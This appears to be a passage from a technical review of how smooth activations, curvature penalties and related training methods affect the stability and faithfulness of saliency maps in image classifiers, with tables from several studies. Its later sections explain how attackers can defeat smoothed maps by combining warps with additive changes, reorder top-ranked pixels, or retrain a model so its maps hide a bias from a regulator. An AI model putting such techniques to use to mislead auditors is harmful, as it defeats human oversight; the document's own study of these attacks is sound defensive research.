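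The accuracy loss on ViT-B/16 was much smaller, but that test did not use softplus, so the 59% does not show that transformers tolerate softplus with a small β. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth activation function, so Mehrpanah and colleagues first trained a version with ReLU and then substituted GELU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It lies below ReLU by at most 0.17, and for standard normal inputs it lowers the average output from 0.40 to 0.28. That shift is less than a third of the one from softplus at β = 1. GELU's second derivative peaks at 0.80, the same as for softplus with β = 3.2, so it also smooths less than softplus at β = 1. The transformer's normalisation layers may have helped too, because they compute their mean from the current image instead of using a stored one.

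On smaller datasets, the benefit of replacing the activation function also depended on the network. Replacement lowered the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.35 to 0.02 and that of a ResNet-34 on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, from 0.27 to 0.14. Switching a small transformer on STL-10 to GELU raised its sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.77. The tables for these datasets give no accuracies, so it is unclear whether the modified ResNets still classified images accurately.

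### How far to trust the sensitivity figures

The attack used 10 steps, while the targeted attacks of 2019 on ordinary maps used 500 or more. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested random changes to the image, and on ResNet-50 these moved several maps further than the attack did. With post-hoc replacement, maps moved by an average of 0.13 under random changes and 0.00 under the attack. With either smooth training or the large learning rate, the averages were 0.15 and 0.10. The worst-case change must move a map at least as far as random changes of the same size do on average, so the attack missed the worst case unless the random changes were larger than the attack allowed.

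The comparison may also favour the ReLU networks. Earlier attacks searched on a softplus copy because the gradient map of a ReLU network's class scores has no slope to follow. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead computed the map from the logarithm of the class probability. The softmax that produces this probability is curved, so the attacker gets a usable slope without a copy. On a ReLU network, that slope reflects only the curvature of the softmax, not which gates are close to switching, whereas on a softplus or GELU network it reflects both. The attack may therefore have been weaker against the five methods that kept ReLU, including the large learning rate.

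Their overall ranking shows that a stability score means little by itself. They ranked the methods on accuracy, sensitivity, computation and the number of settings to tune, and added up the ranks. The large learning rate came first. Post-hoc replacement tied with smooth training and finished ahead of ordinary training, even though the ResNet-50 copy it produced could not classify images. Adding the ranks lets a first place for sensitivity make up for a last place for accuracy.

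### Why a failed copy's stable map is not a defence

A map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero, but it gives the user no information about the prediction. A useful map stays the same when an irrelevant detail of the image changes, but changes when the reason for the prediction does. If the dog moves from the left of the photograph to the right, the highlighted area should move with it. A test that measures only stability would give its best score to the map that never changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues make the same point when they warn that a model may reach maximal robustness only after its accuracy has fallen to chance.

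Random changes moved the ResNet-50 copy's map by 0.13 on average, so the map was not constant. But a copy that performs no better than chance gives the user little reason to think that its map shows what the original network relied on. The test also defines the map using the top-ranked class of the network being explained. If the experimenters applied this definition to the copy, they will often have explained a class that the original did not predict. The 2019 procedure avoids this particular mismatch by taking the class from the original.

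With post-hoc replacement, users would never see the copy's classification errors, because the copy is used only to compute maps. The original ResNet-50 would still classify the images and be right 77% of the time. The church example shows that the copy can misclassify an image and still give a correct map. That example applies only to maps of class scores, because a map computed from probabilities also depends on the probabilities the copy assigns to the other classes. Low accuracy is therefore a reason to doubt the map, but it doesn't measure how faithful the map is. The map still has to be tested against the original network.

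### Pixel flipping

The usual test of a map's faithfulness is *pixel flipping*. The tester erases pixels from the image in order of their relevance in the map, most relevant first, and feeds each version to the original network. If the map correctly shows which pixels the prediction depends on, the network's performance drops quickly.

Suppose an image has four pixels, all with the value 1, and the score is

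S = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄.

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, testers set x₁ to zero first, then x₂, and so on, and the score falls from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. If the map ranks them in the opposite order, the score falls from 10 to 9, 7, 4 and 0. Testers compare the whole curves, and a lower curve indicates a better map.

The 2019 paper that proposed post-hoc replacement reported that smoothing with β of about 1 made maps harder to manipulate and improved their performance in pixel flipping. With β far below 1, the maps were even harder to manipulate but performed poorly in pixel flipping. On this evidence, some smoothing makes a map a better guide to the ReLU network, even though the map is computed from the smoothed network.

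Pixel flipping has weaknesses that may favour smooth maps. An image with thousands of blackened pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the image looks strange. Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) point out that the result also depends on the replacement value and the order of removal. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) prefer to remove whole squares, because removing scattered pixels destroys very little information when the neighbouring pixels still show what was there. A grainy map scatters its top-ranked pixels, while a smooth map tends to place them together, so the smooth map may score better partly because erasing a whole patch does more damage to the image.

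### Why one copy can work while another fails

The favourable 2019 result and the unfavourable 2026 one do not directly contradict each other, because the first measures how well the smoothed copy's map ranks pixels by their importance to the original network, and the second measures how well the copy classifies. But a copy that only guesses would be unlikely to produce good rankings, so smoothing the activations probably disturbed some of the networks more than others.

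The most likely difference is the size of the weighted sums inside the network. If a unit's sums have a standard deviation of 10, its average output is 3.99 with ReLU and 4.05 with softplus at β = 1, an increase of less than 2%. If the standard deviation is 1, the same softplus doubles the average. Dombrowski and colleagues used VGG-16 in their main experiments. The original VGG design has no batch normalisation to keep the standard deviation close to 1, whereas ResNet-50 has it throughout, which generally does so. A β of 1 may therefore smooth VGG-16 mildly and ResNet-50 drastically. Depth would add to the difference, since ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers in which a shift can build up.

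Dombrowski and colleagues needed a larger β to attack DenseNet-121, a network with 121 layers. If a β of 10 is too small for DenseNet-121's maps to resemble the originals, a defence that uses β = 1 is unlikely to produce a close substitute. Batch normalisation cannot fully explain the need for a larger β, because ResNet-18 also has it and needed no adjustment. Depth may have contributed.

An experiment could settle much of this by varying β on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measuring, at each value, how often the smoothed copy agrees with the original's predictions and how well its saliency maps do in pixel flipping. If the scale of the sums is the main cause, the two networks should behave alike once β is adjusted to that scale.

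A user can run the first of these checks on any network by comparing the original's and the copy's predictions on a few hundred images, which need no labels. Frequent disagreement is a good reason to raise β, but agreement is weaker evidence because two networks can reach the same prediction for different reasons, as the two-pixel classifier and its copy do.

### Faithful to small changes or to large ones

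Yeh and colleagues give a formula for each of the two demands on a map. One of these, *max-sensitivity*, is the largest change in the map when the image changes by at most a distance r. A map that is the same for every image scores zero, the best possible score, but they call such a map vacuous.

Their measure of faithfulness, *infidelity*, checks the map's forecasts. If a tester subtracts an amount I from the image, the map h forecasts that the output will fall by I · h, which is each pixel's change multiplied by its relevance and added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast:

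INFD = E[(I · h − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where f is the network's output and the average runs over the changes that the tester considers meaningful. Lower values are better.

The map with the lowest infidelity depends on the changes made to the image. For tiny changes to one pixel at a time, it is the gradient map. For larger random changes, Yeh and colleagues prove that it is a weighted average of integrated gradients, which is a kind of smoothing. They also found that a modest amount of averaging over nearby images lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most cases, making the maps more stable and more faithful.

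The two-pixel classifier shows where this no longer holds. The table below gives the calculated infidelity for two images when the tester raises or lowers the first pixel by 0.2, with equal probability. The image (0.51, 0.50) is close to the kink at x₁ = x₂, while (0.80, 0.50) is far enough away that neither change moves it to the kink.

| Map | Image near the kink | Image far from the kink | Average |
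|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.072 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.036 | 0.0004 | 0.018 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Near the kink, the ReLU map predicts that lowering the first pixel by 0.2 will reduce the output by 0.40. The actual reduction is only 0.02, because the ReLU switches off almost immediately. The softplus map with β = 10 predicts a reduction of 0.21, which is much closer. It does worse than the ReLU map when the pixel is raised, but its average error is half as large. Far from the kink, the ReLU map is exact, so smoothing can only add error. At β = 10 the added error is negligible, and the average infidelity falls by half. At β = 1 most of this improvement is lost, and as β approaches 0 the smoothed map becomes less faithful than the ReLU map.

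This example supports the idea that an intermediate β can improve a map in both respects, as the proposers reported for β of about 1. But the best value depends on how far typical images lie from the kinks and on how large a change the user cares about. A smoothed map may be more useful to a doctor who wants to know what would happen if a whole lesion were absent, because that is a large change. An engineer who suspects that a network reacts to single pixels needs the unsmoothed derivative.

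### What smoothing removes from the map

In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed the explanation gap, a measure of faithfulness on which zero is a perfect score. The original network's plain gradient map already scores zero, so smoothing never improves faithfulness by this measure. Their paper also explains why a stand-in network can have a very different map from the original even when their outputs are nearly the same.

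The explanation treats the network's output as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. Take a function of one input,

f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 · sin(100x).

The fast wave is only 1% as high as the slow one and would be almost invisible on a graph. The derivative is

f′(x) = cos(x) + cos(100x),

in which the two waves are equally high. Differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, so a gradient map strongly amplifies the fastest parts of the output. A stand-in that drops the fast wave changes the output by at most 0.01 but removes half of what the gradient map would show.

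SmoothGrad and many related methods make saliency maps look cleaner by acting as low-pass filters, which keep slow variations and suppress fast ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues question whether the grain this removes is noise. They argue that ReLU's kinks produce real, sharp transitions in the network's output, so some predictions depend heavily on individual pixels. A filtered map hides this dependence from the user. Attackers exploit the same dependence, so filtering can make the map harder to manipulate while leaving the network as sensitive as before.

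Their approximation of the gap counts only the high-frequency components of the network's output and assumes that the smoothed network preserves the low-frequency ones. That is reasonable for SmoothGrad, which averages the original network's outputs. It is doubtful for a softplus copy with a small β, because the shifts in average activation also alter the low-frequency components. A copy whose accuracy falls from 77% to 10% has lost much more than high-frequency detail. Replacing the activations after training can therefore be less faithful to the original network than averaging over noise, even when both produce equally smooth maps.

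Mehrpanah and colleagues compare methods using a map's *expected frequency*, which is higher for grainier maps. They use the change in this number as a stand-in for the explanation gap. On a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, the ReLU gradient map had an expected frequency of 0.390 in the paper's scaled units. SmoothGrad lowered it by 0.104, to 0.286. The comparison did not include post-hoc softplus replacement.

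The stand-in measure can miss serious errors because it does not depend on where the relevance lies. Flipping a map from left to right would not change its expected frequency, so the measured gap would be zero even if the map highlighted the wrong side of the image. Although a large change in expected frequency shows that a method has altered the map, a small change does not show that the map is faithful.

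The same experiment included a network trained with softplus at β = 0.9. Its plain gradient map had an explanation gap of zero and an expected frequency of 0.202, well below that of the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map.

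## Training the network with smooth activations

The ResNet-50 copy failed because training had fitted its weights to ReLU. If the network has softplus from the start, training fits the weights to softplus instead. Training adjusts the later layers to the larger inputs, and batch normalisation stores the means and standard deviations that softplus produces. The user takes both the prediction and the gradient map from this network, so the map is the derivative of the function that made the prediction.

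Training can correct the shift in score that smoothing causes. In the two-pixel classifier, replacing the max with a smooth activation at β = 10 raises the score at x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.50 from 0.52 to 0.65. If training also adds a bias of −0.14, the score falls back to 0.51. The gradient map is still (1.05, −0.05), far from the ReLU classifier's (2, −1), but it is now correct for the classifier in use, whose score rises by 1.05 times any small increase in the first pixel's brightness.

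The same holds for gradient × input and integrated gradients. For LRP and guided backpropagation, smooth training only ensures that the user applies their backward rules to the right network.

In return, a β that is too small now spoils the predictions as well, because there is no ReLU network to fall back on.

### Accuracy and stability on CIFAR-10

In their 2020 preprint, Dombrowski and colleagues trained 145 versions of a small image classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They varied the activation function and the strengths of weight decay and a curvature penalty. To test each network, they added normally distributed noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and computed the PCC between each image's gradient maps with and without the noise. The highest noise level had a standard deviation of 0.025, which is 2.5% of the range of pixel values, or about 6 steps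 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The table gives results at that noise level for networks trained without the curvature penalty.

| Activation | Accuracy, no weight decay | PCC, no weight decay | Accuracy, weight decay 0.0005 | PCC, weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75% | 0.32 | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.61% | 0.34 | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 85.60% | 0.39 | 88.76% | 0.53 |
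| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.60% | 0.61 | 86.80% | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 84.51% | 0.67 | 85.36% | 0.67 |

With weight decay, setting β to 5 raises the PCC from 0.45 to 0.53 without visibly reducing accuracy. Lowering β to 1 raises the PCC to 0.63 but reduces accuracy by almost two percentage points. Without weight decay, accuracy holds steady down to β = 1, but it is lower from the start. At β = 1, the network with weight decay has both the higher PCC and the higher accuracy.

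Accuracy differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the preprint lists a single network for each setting and some are outliers. One network with β = 0.5 and a very weak curvature penalty reached only 78.10%, while a penalty ten times as strong gave 85.76%. The slightly higher accuracy with β = 10 than with ReLU is therefore not evidence that softplus improves predictions.

The average Hessian norm fell as β decreased. Without weight decay, it fell from about 504 at β = 10 to 59 at β = 1. That is a factor of 8.5, close to the factor of 10 by which the theoretical bound falls when the weights stay the same. With weight decay of 0.0005, it fell only from 92 to 28. The bound describes the worst case over all inputs, so the average over real images may fall by a different factor.

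Weight decay provides much of the benefit even without softplus. On the ReLU network, weight decay of 0.0005 raised accuracy by almost three percentage points and the PCC from 0.32 to 0.45. Increasing the weight decay tenfold gave 86.10% accuracy and a PCC of 0.62, close to the 86.80% and 0.63 obtained using softplus with β = 1 and weight decay of 0.0005.

Softplus does have an advantage for very small changes to the image. At the lowest noise level, 0.005, the softplus network in that comparison has a PCC of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the ReLU network. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but one pair of networks is weak evidence for it.

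### Penalising curvature during training

A small β limits curvature indirectly, through the shape of the activation function. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried to reduce it directly, by adding the squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian to the training loss:

L = L₀ + ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖²,

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the training images and ζ sets the strength of the penalty.

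Computing the full Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image would take one backward pass for each of its 3,072 colour values. The experimenters avoided this with a random estimate:

1. Draw a random vector v with one standard normal number per colour value.
2. Compute the gradient map and multiply it by v, entry by entry. The sum of the products is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the image. The result is the vector Hv.
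4. Use the squared length of Hv as the estimate of ‖H‖².

The estimate is right on average because the entries of v are independent. In the expansion of ‖Hv‖², the products of different entries of v average to zero and the squares average to one, which leaves the sum of the squared entries of H.

For the two-pixel classifier with β = 10 and x₁ = x₂, the Hessian H has rows (5, −5) and (−5, 5), so its squared norm is 100. The draw v = (1, 0.2) gives Hv = (4, −4) and estimates the squared norm as 32, while v = (1.5, −0.5) gives an estimate of 200. Estimates from single draws vary this much when all the curvature lies in one direction. In a real network the curvature is spread over many directions, and the estimate from one draw per image was off by only about 6%.

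The penalty needs a smooth activation function, because with ReLU the estimate would be zero and training would have nothing to reduce. Wang and colleagues describe the same obstacle for a related idea, in which training would search for the nearby image whose map differs most and then reduce that difference. Softplus would make the search possible, but they judged that it would take too much computation for most users.

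The next table shows what the penalty achieved at β = 10 without weight decay, again at a noise level of 0.025.

| Penalty ζ | Accuracy | PCC | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 | 504 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 85.65% | 0.60 | 57 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 85.74% | 0.73 | 21 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 85.56% | 0.84 | 8.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 84.12% | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 10⁻³ | 82.40% | 0.94 | 1.2 |

A penalty of ζ = 10⁻⁵ raised the PCC from 0.34 to 0.84 without changing accuracy. No β in the grid came close to that PCC without the penalty at a comparable accuracy. With this penalty, β made little difference. The PCC was 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.82 for β = 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, and accuracy was about a point lower at the two smallest β values. In this experiment, softplus was most useful for making the curvature trainable, and a moderate β did that as well as a small one.

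The methods can also be combined. With weight decay of 0.0005, β = 5 and ζ = 10⁻⁵, the network classified 87.75% of the test images correctly and had a PCC of 0.83. The ReLU network with the same weight decay was less than one percentage point more accurate but had a PCC of 0.45.

The PCC also rose for other types of map between the plain ReLU network and one with weight decay of 0.0005, β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁶. It went from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. The high starting values for guided backpropagation and LRP are not necessarily a merit, because a map that mostly reproduces the image's edges will be stable whatever the network does. Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their study because it may not be sensitive to the model.

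The Hessian norm alone does not predict stability. The network with β = 10 and weight decay of 0.005 has an average Hessian norm of 9.5 and a PCC of 0.64, while the network in the table with a norm of 8.5 has a PCC of 0.84. This is probably because strong weight decay shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian. The normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues would account for this effect.

### What random noise leaves untested

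The main weakness of the CIFAR-10 results is that nobody attacked these networks. The images that Dombrowski and colleagues call adversarially perturbed contain random noise, whereas an attacker would look for the change that does the most damage.

An attack can change the gradient map much more than random noise of the same size because an image has so many dimensions. If all the curvature at a CIFAR-10 image lies along a single direction, a random step has only about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of its length along that direction. An attacker who knows the direction could change the map about 55 times as much with a step of the same length. If the curvature is the same in every direction, random noise changes the map as much as an attack does. The noise test measures only the average change, so it cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

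The test also favours the curvature penalty over a small β. Small noise σv changes the gradient map by about σHv, and the average squared length of that change is σ²‖H‖², which is the penalty term multiplied by a constant. Training with the penalty therefore reduces almost the same quantity that the test measures, on images from the same collection.

The penalty flattens the function at the training images but may leave sharp bends between them, where an attacker can also search. A small β smooths every activation function at every input. Setting β = 1 might therefore do better than β = 10 with a penalty when an attacker chooses the change, but the grid doesn't show whether it would.

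Tests with noise that turns a few random pixels black or white give some evidence about larger changes. The lowest noise level altered only three pixels per image. Softplus and the curvature penalty still helped, but less than they did against normally distributed noise. Turning a grey pixel white is a large change for that pixel, and the curvature at the starting point is a poorer guide to the network's behaviour over a change that large.

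The 2026 comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues adds little evidence about the worst case, because its attack altered the softplus network's saliency maps less than random changes did.

### Other training methods

Wang and colleagues found a way to penalise curvature without giving up ReLU. They use the Hessian of the training loss instead of the Hessian of a class score, because the softmax makes the loss curved even between kinks. There, the Hessian of the loss is

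H = W (diag(p) − p pᵀ) Wᵀ,

where the columns of W are the gradient maps of the class scores and p is the list of class probabilities. The method adds the largest eigenvalue of this matrix to the loss. For CIFAR-10 it can be read off a matrix of 10 by 10 entries, one row and column per class, so there is no need to handle the full 3,072 by 3,072 Hessian.

This formula leaves out the kinks in the activation function. It measures how strongly the probabilities react to the image, and the network can lower it just by becoming more confident. With two classes at 50% each, the curvature is 0.25 times the squared length of the difference between their gradient maps. At 99% and 1%, the factor is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, even if every gate and gradient map stays the same. The penalty may still help by making the gradient maps of different classes more alike, but the theory about bends in the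 activation function does not explain how.

The evaluation used real attacks, unlike the CIFAR-10 grid. On a ResNet-20, the top-k attack changed the gradient maps of a normally trained network by an average cosine distance of 0.23. The distance fell to 0.15 with the penalty and to 0.18 with adversarial training. Under the targeted attack, the corresponding distances were 0.24, 0.14 and 0.16. The penalty also took less time than adversarial training, at 0.18 hours per pass through the training data compared with 0.24. But these were the same 50-step attacks as before, and even with the penalty, only about 23% of the 20 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 20 under the top-k attack.

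A third method in that comparison, IG-NORM, penalises changes in the integrated gradients map during training. It reduced the cosine distance for the gradient map to 0.04, by far the best figure, but its accuracy was 49.5% on the training data, against 81.2% for the curvature penalty.

Srinivas and colleagues kept the smooth activation and changed its form. To stop softplus's excess over ReLU from building up with depth, they subtract its value at zero:

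s₀(x) = (1/β) ln((1 + e^(βx)) / 2).

This *centred softplus* is zero at x = 0 for every β. It approaches ReLU as β grows and the line x/2 as β approaches zero. Subtracting the constant makes the same correction as the learned bias in the two-pixel classifier, so a network with ordinary softplus could often learn it. Centring applies this correction from the first training step, which matters most in deep networks.

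Centring softplus would not fix post-hoc replacement. For standard normal inputs and β = 1, centred softplus has an average output of 0.11, against 0.40 for ReLU, so the later layers of the modified network would receive inputs that are too small instead of too large.

The training method learns a separate β for each layer and adds the sum of the βs to the loss as a penalty. Each layer can then keep a sharp activation where the task needs it. Training could reduce the penalty without making the network smoother, by lowering the βs and enlarging the weights to compensate. Srinivas and colleagues prevent this by dividing the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by the layer's spectral norm, so that none of these layers can amplify its input.

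Batch normalisation can still amplify its input, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be small. Forcing these layers to also have a norm of one made training fail or diverge. The method instead learns an upper limit on each batch normalisation layer's scaling and penalises the logarithm of that limit. The penalty terms depend only on the network's parameters, so they need no second derivatives. Penalising the Hessian itself requires at least three passes through the network per training step.

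According to Srinivas and colleagues, the resulting networks have much lower curvature and more stable gradients than standard ones, with similar accuracy, and training them takes a fraction of the compute that adversarial training does. Of the methods here, this one follows most directly from the curvature theory, because it controls both factors in the bound, the activation function and the weights.

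Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, smooth a different part of the network: its feature maps, the grids of values that convolutional filters produce. They start from adversarial training and insert a block after the first convolutional or residual block. The inserted block blurs each feature map by averaging over neighbouring positions in the image, then adds the blurred version to the original. This doesn't change the bend in the activation function, although their analysis of a one-layer model attributes unstable saliency maps to that bend and to the size of the weights.

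Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under random noise, and the blur improved their stability further. But adversarial training also greatly reduced accuracy, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 (80.8% with the blur) and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette (66.6% with the blur).

The maps became less stable on another measure, *relative output stability*, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output scores. Lower values are better. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10 it was 2.33 after ordinary training, 2.55 after adversarial training and 2.54 with the blur. On Imagenette the values were 2.74, 2.88 and 2.77. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the blur restores the stability lost in adversarial training. Their figures support this for Imagenette but hardly for CIFAR-10. The measure is also hard to interpret here, because adversarial training makes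 the output scores change less, and dividing by a smaller change gives a larger value even if the map is no less stable.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated gradient maps from the three kinds of network on a scale of 1 to 5. Average trust in the classification rose from 2.02 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. In a direct comparison, 58% found the maps from the network with the blur easiest to understand. Cleaner maps raised people's trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate than the normally trained ones. None of the participants saw a manipulated map, so the study didn't test whether the training protects people from an attack.

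### Networks that already have smooth activations

Many newer networks use GELU instead of ReLU. SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, is also common. Both are smooth, so networks that use them may already have part of the benefit of smooth training.

Comparing second derivatives at zero gives a rough conversion to softplus. GELU matches softplus with a β of about 3.2, and SiLU, whose second derivative is 0.5, matches β = 2. Both lie between β = 5 and β = 1 in the CIFAR-10 grid, where the PCC was 0.53 and 0.63 respectively with weight decay of 0.0005. If GELU and SiLU behaved like softplus with the matching β, replacing them with softplus at β = 1 would raise the PCC by less than 0.10 and lower accuracy by up to two points. A curvature penalty of 10⁻⁵ raised the PCC by 0.30 at β = 5 and lowered accuracy by about one point. Such a penalty can be added to a GELU network without changing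 the activation, because GELU already has the second derivatives the penalty needs.

This is only an estimate, since the grid contains no network with GELU or SiLU. The conversion matches the functions at a single point, and their shapes differ elsewhere. The slope of softplus stays between 0 and 1, but the slopes of GELU and SiLU rise to about 1.13 and 1.10 and dip slightly below zero. As with softplus, the amount of smoothing from GELU and SiLU depends on the size of the weighted sums.

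A user who wants more smoothing can still use SiLU, written as x times the sigmoid of bx, with a smaller b. Its second derivative at zero is b/2, so b = 0.5 matches softplus with β = 1 there. The function is zero at x = 0, so it needs no centring.

Activation functions are only one source of curvature in a transformer. Its attention layers compute weights from the image and multiply them by other values from the image, and their product is curved even if every activation function is a straight line. Srinivas and colleagues leave attention layers out of their analysis. The curvature from attention may be one reason switching a small transformer from ReLU to GELU did not make its maps more stable in the 2026 comparison.

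Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, tested whether smooth activations also protect predictions. They used models that rate image quality as a human viewer would. The attacker makes a barely visible change that raises the rating, for example to win a benchmark for image enhancement software. Replacing every ReLU with a smoother function consistently made the ratings harder to inflate, but sometimes made them agree less well with human judgement.

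These models build on networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so replacing ReLU throughout combines the pre-trained weights with activation functions they were not trained with. Meleshin and colleagues recommend replacing ReLU only in layers without pre-training. This can keep the ratings accurate, but it achieves little in models that add only a few such layers. They found that even full replacement was a weak defence on its own, though it sometimes worked well when combined with defences that change the training procedure.

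The weak effect on ratings is not evidence against smooth activations as a protection for saliency maps. An attacker who wants a higher rating needs a steep output function, and smoothing limits how fast the slope changes, not how large it is. A linear model, for example, has no curvature, so its gradient map is the same for every image, but if its weights are large, a small change to the image can still change its output a lot.

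## Attacks that smoothing does not stop

Post-hoc replacement was tested by its developers against attackers who make small changes to pixel values. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) independently audited smoothing methods. Some of these methods smooth the map itself, as SmoothGrad does by averaging, and others smooth the network's decision surface, which is also the aim of softplus and curvature penalties.

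The audit found that smoothed maps were better than the ordinary gradient map in some settings and worse in others. The smoothed maps were robust mainly against *additive* attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel value. An attacker who combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate them.

The mixed result on quality may partly reflect how strongly a method smooths. On MNIST, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* increased SmoothGrad's noise radius from 0.1 to 2.0. The maps became steadily more stable, but their infidelity first fell and then gradually rose.

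The robustness result narrows the earlier claims but does not refute them. It shows that at least one combination of changes gets past smoothing, which does not mean that every slight distortion will.

### Why a slight shift is a large step

Any altered image equals the original plus some difference, so the two kinds of attack really differ in what the attacker keeps small. In an additive attack it is the change in each pixel value:

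x_adv = x + δ, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Wang and colleagues define an attack on a saliency map in this way, as an added change of limited size. A warp instead keeps the distance that each part of the picture moves small:

x_adv(u, v) = x(u + a(u, v), v + b(u, v)).

Here u and v are the coordinates of a pixel in the warped image, and a and b are the offsets to the point in the original image that supplies its value. If both offsets stay below one pixel and vary smoothly across the image, most people will not notice the warp. A uniform shift is the special case in which a and b are constant across the image.

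A one-pixel shift can change individual pixel values a lot. Where a white collar meets a black coat, a pixel may go from 0 to 1, the full brightness range. If the pixel values of a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25 and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, neighbours typically differ by 0.25 · √(2 · 0.05), or about 0.08. Over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 image, a one-pixel shift then moves the image a distance of about 31. The direct attacks on smoothed maps in 2019 moved the image by at most about 12.

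The curvature bound suggests why this matters, though this is an inference from the theory, not a measurement. The bound limits the change in the map to H* · ℓ, where H* is the largest size of the input Hessian and ℓ is the distance between the images. Suppose smoothing limits the change in a map scaled to length 1 to 0.05 per unit of distance. An additive change of length 12 can then move the map by at most 0.6, an angle of about 35 degrees. The limit for the one-pixel shift is 1.55, enough to produce a map at right angles to the original. If the attacker uses both changes, the limit rises to 2.15 and no longer excludes any map.

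An attacker who combines warping with additive changes can also choose where the additive attack starts. Each warped version of the photograph has its own neighbourhood of images that an additive attack can reach. Smoothing keeps the saliency map fairly constant within each neighbourhood, but does much less to keep it constant between neighbourhoods. The attacker can look for a warp that already moves the map towards the target, then use a small additive change to move it the rest of the way and restore the model's original output.

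The evidence that combined attacks work comes from the audit. The geometry makes this result unsurprising but does not prove it, because a network may respond to warps much less than the bound allows.

Certificates based on noise have the same gap. The one-pixel shift above changes the image by about 300 times the maximum that the main certificates in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* cover.

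### A correct map moves with the image

Unlike an additive perturbation, a shift should move the saliency map along with the object. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tetkova (2023) states that if a transformation leaves the class unchanged, the map should give importance to the same part of the object as before. Tetkova considers failures to meet this requirement more worrying than adversarial attacks, since rotations and similar changes happen all the time without an attacker.

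For a network that ignores shifts completely, the gradient map meets this requirement exactly. Let W be the operation that shifts the image, and suppose that f(Wx) = f(x) for every image. Differentiating both sides gives

∇f(Wx) = W∇f(x),

so the map of the shifted image is the shifted map. (This treats the image as wrapping around at its borders.) The distance between the two images may be 31 or 300, but once the tester lines up the maps, nothing has changed.

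Real image networks have the shift symmetry of convolution only approximately. Many skip positions or pool neighbouring values, so a one-pixel shift changes which pixels are grouped together, whether the network uses softplus or ReLU. Convolution provides no such symmetry for local warps, which stretch one part of the image and compress another.

The curvature theory's bound compares maps at fixed pixel positions, but the user wants to know which part of the object mattered. For example, a linear classifier's gradient map never changes, so when a dog moves across the photograph, the map stays where it was and may now highlight the grass.

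Testers who warp an image have to apply the same warp to the original saliency map before comparing it with the warped image's map. Otherwise, they could record a successful attack when a grainy map had only moved with the image.

### Attacks on the ranking of pixels

Even an attacker limited to additive changes may not need to replace the whole map. Users often look only at the most relevant pixels, so changing which pixels rank highest can be enough.

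A limit of H* · ℓ on the change in the map protects the ranking of pixels by relevance only if the relevance values are far enough apart. Two pixels are certain to keep their order if their values differ by more than √2 · H* · ℓ. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which one value falls while the other rises. If thousands of pixels have nearly equal relevance, a tiny change in the map can reorder them, however smooth the network is.

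*Reviews and responses (NeurIPS 2022)* (2023) describes *ERAttack*, which directly manipulates the ranking of pixels by saliency. Its developers tested it against softplus smoothing, Hessian penalties and their own training method, R2ET. Their theoretical bounds suggest that shrinking the Hessian may not be enough, so R2ET also widens the saliency gap between the top pixels and the rest.

Smoothing can even narrow the gap between the two pixels' saliency values. In the two-pixel classifier, the ReLU map (2, −1) has a gap of 3, but the softplus map with β = 10, (1.05, −0.05), has a gap of only 1.1. Turning that softplus map into (0.1, 0.9) required lowering the first pixel by 0.28, but lowering the first pixel by 0.10 is enough to make the second outrank it. Smoothing still helps in this example, because the ReLU map flips far more easily, but a test that requires the attacker to match a full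 target map overstates the benefit.

### Changing the network instead of the image

Whoever supplies a network can alter its weights so that its saliency maps mislead on unaltered images. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a developer who finds that an income model relies on race. Instead of removing the bias, the developer retrains the model to hide it from a regulator.

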